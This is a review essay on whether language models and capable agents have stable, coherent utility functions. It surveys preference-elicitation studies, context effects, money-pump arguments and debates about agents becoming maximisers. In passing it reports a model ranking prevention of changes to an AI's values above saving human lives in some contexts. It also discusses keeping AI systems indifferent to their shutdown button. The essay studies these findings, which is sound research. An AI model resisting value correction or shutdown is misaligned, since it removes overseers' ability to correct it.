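In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a result like Shah's for goals and beliefs together. Every deterministic policy is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal, given suitable beliefs about the environment. For instance, the agent might believe that a single departure from its policy would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't identify which goals and beliefs are most useful to attribute, and suspect that this depends on limits on the agent's memory and computing power. *Interpreting systems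 as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes also looking inside the system. Given a particular decision problem in which some facts are hidden, one can in principle check whether the system's internal states behave like beliefs about those facts and whether it acts optimally given those beliefs.

Beliefs inferred from behaviour can be misleading. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent needs to succeed only once. Nine times in ten it succeeds immediately, without noticing, and ends up in situation X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it ends up in situation Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell X from Y, but it should always choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who thought the agent wanted to succeed at every step would conclude that it believed it was in Y, although it is in X 90 per cent of the time.

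An agent may also miss its goal because it lacks ability or has a false belief. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a later method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates an agent's abilities in controlled tests, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses false beliefs by extracting a language model's picture of its surroundings, and its plans, from its internal activity during a navigation task. Researchers can then check whether a move that seems aimless makes sense given that picture.

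## Do the choices of large language models fit one utility function?

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about what it prefers, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. This has let them fit utility functions to far more choices than they could collect from a person, and check whether the same function still fits when the wording, the setting or the task changes.

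### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Since 500 states form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a sample, favouring states they had rarely compared and pairs whose estimated utilities were close.

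They then fitted Thurstone's random utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility and an amount of noise. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit better for larger language models. Larger models also produced fewer preference cycles. The largest produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices.

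A ranking without cycles needn't obey expected utility, so the researchers added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the models' choices and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models grew, even when a model had to estimate the odds itself. For instance, a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election had roughly the utility one gets by averaging over the possible candidates. The method doesn't guarantee this match, because Thurstone's model measures the gap between two outcomes by how consistently a language model picks the better one, not by the gambles it will accept. The models still didn't satisfy expected utility exactly.

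Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probes estimated an outcome's utility from a model's activity while it read that outcome alone. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. Large models therefore hold information about how they will rank an outcome before they see the alternative. But a probe can also pick up information that a network never uses. Showing that the choices depend on this information would require changing it and checking whether the choices change, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network.

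One finding is hard to reconcile with a single utility function that stays the same over time. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum 1 to 60 months later, and GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its face value. If k is 0.1, $130 in six months is worth about $81 now, so $100 now is better. A year earlier, the $130 is worth slightly more than the $100 ($46.40 against $45.50). An agent that always discounted from its own present would therefore prefer the $130 at first and switch to the $100 as the date approached. The study couldn't detect such reversals, because every choice included $1,000 available immediately.

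Of Mazeika and colleagues' results, the exchange rates drew the most attention. In GPT-4o, utility rose with the logarithm of the number of lives N, U = a·ln N + b, and comparing the curves for Japan and the United States gave a rate of roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curves are logarithmic, a small shift in one of them can change the rate greatly. If two curves have the same slope a, the rate is e^(gap/a), where the gap is the vertical distance between them. With a slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.46 gives a rate of 10, and a gap of 0.32 gives a rate of 5.

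### When position decides the answer

Language models often favour the option that comes first or has a certain label. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt offers no way to state it. They therefore averaged the answers for each pair over both orders, so that always answering "A" counts as a 50 per cent preference for each option. Averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

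Averaging over the two orders changes what counts as coherent. GPT-4o's two answers about the car and the $3,000 contradict each other, but their average is consistent with valuing both options equally. The fitted function then describes a model's average behaviour over both orders, although anyone who uses the model sees the options in only one.

A model can also look nearly indifferent when it slightly prefers the car but favours the label A more strongly. Suppose, in a logit model of its choices, that the preference for the car is 1 and the bonus for whichever option is labelled A is 3. The model picks the car 98 per cent of the time when the car is A and 12 per cent of the time when it is B, an average of 55 per cent. Without the bonus, it would pick the car 73 per cent of the time. Averaging the answers gets the order right here but understates the strength of the preference.

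### Reading utilities from token scores

With some models, researchers can remove the bonus more directly. Before a language model writes its next token, a word or piece of a word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It then divides the scores by a number called the temperature, which sets how random the output is, and converts them to probabilities with the logit formula. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this relationship to read utilities from the scores for "A" and "B" in seven models with public weights. For five proprietary models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated answers or, for some tests, from reported token probabilities. They presented every pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps, which cancels any constant bonus for position.

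Any set of scores defines a utility function for a single prompt, so the shared formula isn't evidence of a stable preference. But the utility function may differ between prompts. Buchanan and Foster tested whether it does, using choices between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. A perfect score in the table is 1.

| What the choices should do | Scores of the 12 models |
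|---|---|
| Favour an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1 for every model |
| Pass through indifference as one investment gradually improves | 1 for every model |
| Form no cycles | 0.857 to 1 |
| Treat two identical investments alike, whatever their labels | 0 to 0.836 |
| Keep the same odds between two investments when a worse third one is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models compared the investments mostly consistently, but the presentation of the options affected their choices. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below 0.95 for avoiding cycles. When the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. This is harmless in itself, because either answer gives the same investment. The sensitivity to a third option matters more. In a single comparison, Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 would mean that the third option changed the odds between the first two by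 a factor of about 15. That could lower a model's probability of picking its favourite of the two from 98 to 78 per cent, which preserves the ranking, or from 73 to 15 per cent, which reverses it.

Chang and colleagues found the same sensitivity to other options in their watch experiment. A model's order of preference can be fairly stable even when the strength of its preferences is not, and exchange rates calculated from choice frequencies depend on that strength.

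Buchanan and Foster also fitted a simple utility function, V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the squared standard deviation plus μ², and β measures aversion to risk. Every model was averse to risk, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. With Qwen's β, an investment with an expected return of 15 per cent and a standard deviation of 35 has a higher value than one with an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 20. With Ministral's β, the safer investment has the higher value. In the seven open models, the function explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the corrected score gaps.

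The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function. With target β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, its choices on new investments gave estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Training almost eliminated its preference for one label over another. Its score for ignoring a worse third option rose from 0.920 to 0.948 with the first target but fell to 0.800 with the second. These results concern immediate, one-token answers about investments, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

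### Five kinds of writing

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the same utilities when the prompt changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options, and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, but the model's only task was still to indicate which of two states it preferred.

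In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared these choices with the ones the models made when asked the question on its own. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

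In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also measured the effects of rewording the prompt and changing the temperature.

| What changed in the prompt or settings | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Writing context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 3 of 30 (10%) |
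| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5 per cent of such comparisons would be significant by chance alone, so temperature had no detectable effect. Context mattered much more than wording, making a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons across all five models.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, nuclear war, and changes to the AI itself. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstone model in each context. Rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 still allows typical moves of about four places. The average move was 2.5 places, with the smallest moves for world events such as nuclear war (1.4) and the largest for animals (3.1) and human lives (2.9).

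Some sensitive rankings changed with the context. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Exchange rates varied more than rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. This factor ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates exaggerates the usual difference. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55. Random error would also push both figures above 1. We can't estimate how much of the 2.47-fold difference rewording and temperature would produce, because the comparison with them covers only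 the country questions.

These rates also mean something different from those in *Utility Engineering*. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divided one outcome's utility by another's. That ratio gives the number of lives in one region that equal a life in another only if utility is proportional to the number of lives, but Mazeika and colleagues found that utility rises with the logarithm of that number. The ratio does measure relative strength of preference, which Trhlik and colleagues showed depends on context.

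It is less clear whether more capable models depend more on context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most statistically significant changes in rank and Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest, but their average moves were almost the same size (2.6 and 2.7 places). A shift of a given size is easier to detect in a model that answers more consistently. Claude's exchange rates, however, did vary more.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the choices changed. The model's preferences may have changed, or it may have been predicting what would suit a Reddit post. In the second case, a fixed utility function could describe the choices in every context if its outcomes included how well an answer suits the readers. The context might also change the model's beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, describes a method that would help check this last possibility.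 The researchers ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then estimate which utilities would make that decision the best one given those probabilities.

### Other effects of context

Shopping choices depend on context too. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised premium choices by 248 per cent. This is weak evidence against a fixed utility function, since a treat is arguably a different outcome from a routine purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised premium choices by only 36 per cent, but this is harder to reconcile with a fixed utility function because the buyer gets the same product at the same price.

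In games where models divided money, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits, and that hiding the social setting moved their choices away from equality. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared how often models endorsed a principle with how often they followed it in concrete cases. On average, the two frequencies differed by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of that difference is weak evidence of inconsistency. One question asked whether people value looks over money in a partner, and the matching case asked the model to choose a partner as "Peter". Someone could truthfully say what people value and still choose differently as Peter. Another pair changed the number of people a swerving car would kill from one to two, which could change the choice even under a fixed utility function.

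Developers have also tested their models' preferences. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a forum post, describes how Anthropic rated tasks in its system card for Claude 4 by the model's choices between them, with doing nothing set at 0. A positive rating means that the model would rather do the task than opt out, which a ranking of tasks alone can't show. As Trhlik and colleagues note, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model's choices shifted substantially with who asked and how. That test covered a single family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

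### Is there a stable core?

Someone who thinks that language models have stable values can accept all these context effects. On this view a model has a core function V that holds everywhere, plus a smaller correction d for each context:

U(s, c) = V(s) + d(s, c)

The correlation of 0.96 between contexts supports this, as do the checks with translations and software logs and the near absence of cycles in the investment choices. Even the shifts in how a model ranks human lives are partly what one would expect from a stable core, because small influences could easily change the ranking if the model valued lives in all regions almost equally.

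But much of the agreement comes from comparisons that almost any sensible agent would make the same way, such as preferring a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war. When the researchers ranked only the outcomes about human lives, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71, and for Qwen it was 0.42. The shared core of preferences therefore tells us least about close tradeoffs like these, which are usually the ones that worry people about a model's values.

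Description length gives a rough idea of how much the corrections matter. If the utilities in two contexts follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.96 means that the contexts disagree about roughly 9 per cent of pairs, or a little over 100 of the 1,225. Listing these exceptions takes more than 500 bits, but a whole new ranking of the 50 outcomes takes only 214. Even at this correlation, then, a separate ranking for each context is shorter than one fixed ranking with lists of exceptions. A common ranking with a small shift for each outcome would probably be a little shorter still, since most outcomes move only a few places. Such a ranking is a contextual utility function with a large shared part, close to what the defenders describe.

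The shifts in the country experiment also followed a pattern. All five models favoured the Global South more than usual in the video script and the Global North more than usual in the bare question. A core estimated only from bare questions would therefore be biased towards the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could instead fit V in four contexts and test how well it predicts choices in the fifth.

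### Do preferred outcomes motivate a model?

A utility function that predicts a model's choices may not predict what the model will work to get. Mazeika and colleagues went beyond A-or-B choices by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But these answers are still stated preferences, and giving them takes no effort.

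In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested how much effort models make. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, over saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. Some of those choices were easy to predict because models prefer to save more lives rather than fewer, as noted in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about such an experiment. But accuracy was 92.1 per cent even for the policies, which did not involve numbers of lives.

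The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing the outcomes. The researchers also ran the contest with prompts that differed in other ways.

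| Difference between the two prompts | Share of contests won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The 95 per cent interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which allows for a small effect but rules out one as large as the appeal's. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work when they had the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a contest with nothing at stake.

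This result doesn't by itself show that the models were indifferent to the outcomes. If a utility maximiser lost nothing by making an effort, it would write as well as it could for any outcome it valued, whether it ranked that outcome high or low. But then the appeal for effort shouldn't have improved the work so much, because the models would already have been doing their best. Perhaps the models learned from the appeal what the judges would like. For example, the appeal made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer reports. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed.

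The models' work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models didn't simply ignore the stated consequences. This could be a real preference affecting effort, or a weaker form of the refusals that developers train into models. The experiment can't separate the two because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught models to reject. The experiment does show that a ranking fitted to pairwise choices can be very accurate and still fail to predict how well a model works towards the things it ranks. The researchers left out the most capable models because of the cost.

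In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute got a more mixed result. They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare, in pairs, 72 entities that could receive donations. The models' pairwise choices agreed closely with the rankings they gave when asked directly. The researchers then checked whether these preferences predicted behaviour in separate conversations.

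| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities a user should give to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of a $100,000 donation | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give such advice | More common for less-preferred entities in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions that would earn an entity money | Slightly higher for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no clear relation in two |
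| Success at research and hacking tasks | No detectable relation |

The advice question is close to the question that measured the preferences. It also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to use its own ranking. The reading questions are a better test of motivation, and the effects on them were tiny. The model with the clearest effect answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred. The research and hacking tasks used only ten entities per model, so an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected.

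Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects. Training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences whenever a user needs a task done. If so, the preferences could reappear where that training has less influence. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations from the training data that are strong enough to order a list but not to guide work. Comparing versions of the same model with more and less helpfulness training would help decide between these explanations. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they didn't test whether a model that plans at length would pursue what it prefers.

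The gap that Abels and colleagues found between questionnaires and games also causes prediction errors. When they used fits to the questionnaire answers to predict final rounds, the most consistent error was in how much money the model ended up with.

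## Are capable agents pushed towards one fixed utility function?

The rates at which today's language models trade one thing they value for another change with context. Some AI safety researchers expect these changes to shrink as systems become more capable, because an agent with conflicting preferences wastes things it values. If they are right, a fixed utility function will describe future systems better than present ones.

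### The exploitation argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that expected utility can represent a system's preferences unless the system has "vulnerabilities" that cost it resources and gain it nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, later developed the argument. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) restated it step by step:

1. If an agent violates any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, somebody can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
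2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. They will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximised expected utility.

The money pump against cyclic preferences is the simplest case of step 1. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent pays one cent for each of three swaps: an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and three cents less.

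Rohin Shah turned this into a small theorem. Let a(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to swap x for y, with a negative number if it would have to receive money. If no circle of swaps has a positive total, nobody can pump the agent. So if it pays a cent to go from apple to cherry and another to go from cherry to banana, it must demand at least two cents to go from banana back to apple. We can then give every item a value v such that

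a(x, y) ≤ v(y) − v(x)

for every pair. To find v(y), pick a starting item and take the largest total the agent would pay along any route from there to y. The agent never pays more for a swap than the swap adds to v. But it may pay less, or refuse to swap in either direction, so ruling out money pumps doesn't fully determine its choices.

An agent whose preferences violate independence, as in the Allais choices, can be money-pumped. Suppose it prefers a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 of 100 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34, but prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. A switch determines whether all 34 tickets pay $2,400 or 33 of them pay $2,500 and the other pays nothing. The switch starts at $2,400, and the agent pays a cent before the draw to set it to $2,500. If the agent then learns that the drawn ticket is among the 34, it pays another cent to switch back, because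 it can now have $2,400 for certain. Whichever ticket is drawn, the agent ends up one or two cents worse off than if it had left the switch alone.

### Does a capable agent have to avoid every exploit?

Bales rejects both premises. For step 1, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has collected money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't swap B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Let A⁻ be A minus a penny, which the agent still prefers to B. The agent then also prefers A⁻ to any gamble between A and C, so it will pay the penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, or even a one in a billion risk. This is strange, but paying does remove some risk, so the agent isn't sure to lose.

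Bales doubts the reply that capable systems will avoid this behaviour too, because a system designed to promote wellbeing might reasonably pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of infinite suffering. A swindler who promised it infinite benefits for £100 might still get nothing, since the system would look for a better use of the money. A simpler reply is to drop continuity. An agent's values are then represented by a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. This is still close to a utility function, so the gap in step 1 weakens the argument only to a limited extent.

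Step 2 is more doubtful. The argument for it is that developers and AI systems themselves will work hard to make AI competent, that market selection will favor competent AI, and that exploitable preferences make an agent less competent. But company boards also face strong competition, and many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Alice and Bob may outvote Carol to prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may outvote Alice to prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may outvote Bob to prefer Z to X. Companies survive this because an agent with cyclic preferences loses money only if someone actually exploits them. That person would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and own the goods to trade, and could often profit more easily by lying.

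Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks. Exactly maximising expected utility over a detailed description of the world needs more computation than any machine could perform. An agent may also have reasons to keep cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and considers building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, but the agent prefers C to A, so it has a reason not to build the successor.

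Ordinary events can lead an agent round a circle of choices that leaves it worse off, even without an adversary. Bales grants this, but it is a reason to remove only the cycles that such events trigger. Defenders of the argument answer that they never predicted perfect coherence, only enough that people can't rely on the remaining inconsistencies to shut a system down. Bales's view is close to this, since Bales also expects a push towards approximate maximisation, strongest in situations that an agent often meets or in which others are likely to exploit it. A courier robot under such pressure would soon stop making circular swaps at the depot, but might keep inconsistent preferences about trades that nobody offers.

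Bales adds that every policy maximises some utility function, so we can't predict anything from the conclusion without also knowing something about what the system cares about, and the exploitation argument doesn't provide that information.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The exploitation argument depends on a theorem that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI safety cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

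Completeness matters most because Gustafsson's other money pumps assume it. An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if we add a dollar to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

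The standard money pump involves an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse option, A⁻, but has no preference between B and either of them. The agent starts with A, may swap it for B, and may then swap B for A⁻. It might make both swaps and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, the agent may still swap A for B, but it then refuses A⁻.

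If the agent knows which offers are coming and plans ahead, the rule never makes it act against its preferences. Suppose it has passed up A, and the rule bars B because B is worse than A, leaving only C. The rule would force a bad choice if C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, so an agent that planned ahead would have kept A.

Gustafsson objected that when the agent chooses between B and A⁻, it has no reason to care that A was once available. Thornley replied that even if this is right about rationality, the dispute is about what capable machines will do. Such machines may well follow a rule that protects them from the money pump for completeness and has no downside, and they can remember their past options better than people can. Bales, however, suspects that this money pump does work as a guide to how AI systems will behave.

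Another objection is that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up A for B, it acts as though it preferred B to A⁻. Thornley agrees, but only for agents that have turned down a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time or never happen.

The strongest pressure on an agent to fill gaps in its preferences may be the gains it misses by leaving them. John Wentworth and David Lorell showed with their pizza committee that members who veto each other's swaps can all do better by signing a contract that completes the committee's preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* extends this to single agents, which could rewrite their own preferences or have designers or evolution do it for them. The post also proposes a test with real markets, which most economists say do not behave like one agent with one utility function. If the argument is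 right, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. If nobody can, the contracts may cost more to arrange than they yield. A single agent might likewise gain too little from filling a gap to justify the effort. Filling one can take a lot of thought, and an agent that does it carelessly may create a cycle and become easier to exploit.

This dispute affects Thornley's proposal to build AI systems with no preference between having their shutdown button pressed and left alone, so that they wouldn't spend resources on influencing which happens. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, the proposal needs some way to prevent this.

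### Preferences that change with time

Making choices depend on the agent's past, as Thornley's rule does, can also help an agent whose preferences change. Suppose an agent values every future reward at half its full amount, however far away it is. It can have 10 points at time 1 or 15 points at time 2. At time 0 these are worth 5 and 7.5 to it, so it prefers the 15. At time 1 the 10 points are worth the full 10 and the 15 are still worth 7.5, so it now prefers the 10.

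In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that an agent that discounts rewards by their distance from the present avoids such reversals only if each further period of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. If every period halved the value, the 15 points would be worth 3.75 at time 0, and the agent would want the 10 from the start. GPT-4o's answers about delayed money followed a curve that doesn't meet this condition.

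The agent's outcome depends on how it treats its later self. A naive chooser assumes that it will stick to its present plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan it can expect to carry out. A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it even after its preferences have changed.

The table adds two complications to the basic choice. One is a lock, offered at time 0, that guarantees the later reward but cuts it from 15 points to 13. The other is a trader who offers to swap tickets for the rewards and charges 1 point per swap. The agent starts with a ticket for the 10 points. The trader offers to swap it for a ticket for the 15 points at time 0, and to reverse the swap at time 1.

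| Chooser | Basic choice | With the lock on offer | With the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait, then takes 10 | Sees no need for the lock, takes 10 | Pays twice, ends with 8 |
| Sophisticated | Takes 10 | Buys the lock, gets 13 | Refuses the first exchange, gets 10 |
| Resolute | Waits, gets 15 | Refuses the lock, gets 15 | Pays once, ends with 14 |

The naive chooser pays to exchange its ticket and then pays to undo the exchange. No fixed utility function over points and dates describes these choices, but a function that changes with time describes them exactly.

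The sophisticated chooser escapes the trader, but a fixed function doesn't describe it either. It gives up 2 points for a lock that only removes an option, which an agent with a fixed function of points and dates would never do. Peter Hammond, another economist, gave a sharper example in 1976. A person's first choice is to try a drug once and stop, their second is to abstain, and their last is to become addicted. But after trying the drug, they would prefer to continue. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and abstains. If addiction were impossible, the same person would try the drug once. Removing an option they don't choose has changed their choice between the other two, which no fixed ranking of the three outcomes allows.

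A fixed function does describe the resolute chooser, as long as we know when it made its plan. At both times it acts to maximise

U = x₀ + x₁/2 + x₂/2

where x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the points it receives at each time. If it had first heard of the offer at time 1, with no plan in place, it would have taken the 10.

Both choosers in the example have an incentive to adopt a fixed function. At time 0, the naive and the sophisticated chooser would each do better by their own standards if they could freeze their present preferences without giving anything up. The sophisticated chooser knows this and would do it. But at time 1 it would want the change undone, so the incentive is to fix whichever preferences the agent has when it first becomes able to rewrite itself.

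### Caring about what didn't happen

A resolute agent can also escape the money pump that uses the switch. It pays one cent before the draw to set the switch to $2,500, which gives it the gamble it wants, and it leaves the switch there afterwards. Its preferences still violate independence.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of idealised agents, bases a broader objection on cases like this. As far as he knows, every argument for expected utility assumes that an agent stops caring about possibilities once its observations rule them out. An updateless agent still cares about them, because it follows the policy that is best from the standpoint it had before it observed anything. Garrabrant argues that agents which are stable when they reflect on themselves will be updateless, and concludes that utility theory is a theoretical mistake, which is a stronger claim than that humans don't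 fit it.

In a familiar example, a parent has one treat and two children, Anna and Ben. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the treat but prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. This preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either one. If the coin favours Anna and the parent then disregards the fact that Ben could have won, the same preference for fairness leads the parent to toss a second time, and then a third. An updateless parent, who still takes Ben's chance of winning into account, gives Anna the treat after the first toss.

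Expected utility can still describe this preference if we count "Anna gets the treat after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. This again enlarges the domain, and it makes the utility function depend on things that could have happened but didn't. The objection removes one reason for thinking that violating independence would harm capable agents, but it doesn't show that they will violate it, because an updateless agent may also rank its policies by expected utility in the ordinary way.

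### Would an agent with changeable values become a maximiser?

DragonGod argues against strong coherence based on how agents come to exist. People can write simple programs with permanent goals, but they don't know how to design a sophisticated mind by hand and can only find one through a search-like process, such as the repeated small adjustments of machine learning. DragonGod argues that such processes produce values that depend on context and keep changing. For instance, fear, play and friendship helped mammals reproduce, but mammals value them for their own sake, and reproduction never became their one permanent goal.

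DragonGod's second premise is that agents with such values won't turn themselves into maximisers, because a single fixed goal would destroy most of what they now care about. DragonGod would refuse a pill that turned whoever took it into an expected-utility maximiser, and asks readers whether they would take it.

The pill that would give an agent a fixed utility function is unattractive if that function is simple. It is less clear that an agent should refuse a function fitted to all its present tradeoffs, including how they vary with context. The agent would mainly lose the chance for its values to change later, which some people care about and others may not. A series of small changes could also leave an agent with a fixed utility function. DragonGod would gladly take a pill that weakened one desire that interferes with others. A commenter asked where a long series of such pills would lead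 if more of them increased coherence than reduced it.

The same commenter argued that parts of a mind that cooperate achieve more than parts that obstruct each other, so a small group of cooperating parts could gradually take over. DragonGod replied that a learned influence has different weights in different contexts, so no such group would keep fixed weights.

Even if these agents don't modify themselves, they may build maximisers. DragonGod answers that, if only search can produce sophisticated minds, neither people nor future AI systems will know how to build a competent maximiser. The reply was that any capable mind could supply the parts if someone put it inside a loop that proposes plans, scores them with a fixed function and carries out the best. The result would be inefficient at first, and a bad idea for most goals, but determined builders could improve it. This reply concerns what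 somebody might decide to build, so it does not refute DragonGod's claim about what learning tends to produce.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that learning itself leads an agent from many values to one goal. In one of his examples, a camper in a forest at night hears crunching and is suddenly alert, without knowing why. This reflex works only in situations like those in which it formed. If the camper works out that its purpose is to avoid ambush, they can also camp away from a noisy waterfall, watch for movement in the grass, or teach a child what to listen for.

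Ruthenis expects a capable mind to repeat this step. "Don't get ambushed" and "leave fights you can't win" both suggest a broader goal, staying alive. Together with making loved ones happy and gathering resources for the tribe, that goal might suggest something like human prosperity, and so on until one goal covers everything. In his account, training encourages this because an agent with only its old habits would do badly in unfamiliar surroundings, where an agent that pursued the training objective directly could work out whatever habits it needed. Training cannot easily write the objective into the agent, so it rewards the agent for working out what its habits are for. The resulting goal may be close to the objective without matching it.

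Alex Turner doubted that a planner would take control from the learned influences. He thought it more likely that those influences would use the planner as a tool. He also asked what the combined goal would be for a network that had learned to value diamonds and ice cream, and found the account hard to connect to any concrete system.

The early steps in Ruthenis's story are more convincing than the last ones. The camper gains a definite benefit from understanding the reflex, and can check the explanation against past nights in the forest. But those nights provide no evidence of how much of the tribe's food a friend's happiness is worth. An agent that combines the two goals in one utility function has to invent an exchange rate between them for situations it has never faced, and the rate is useful only if the goals conflict in those situations.

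### Does training penalise going in circles?

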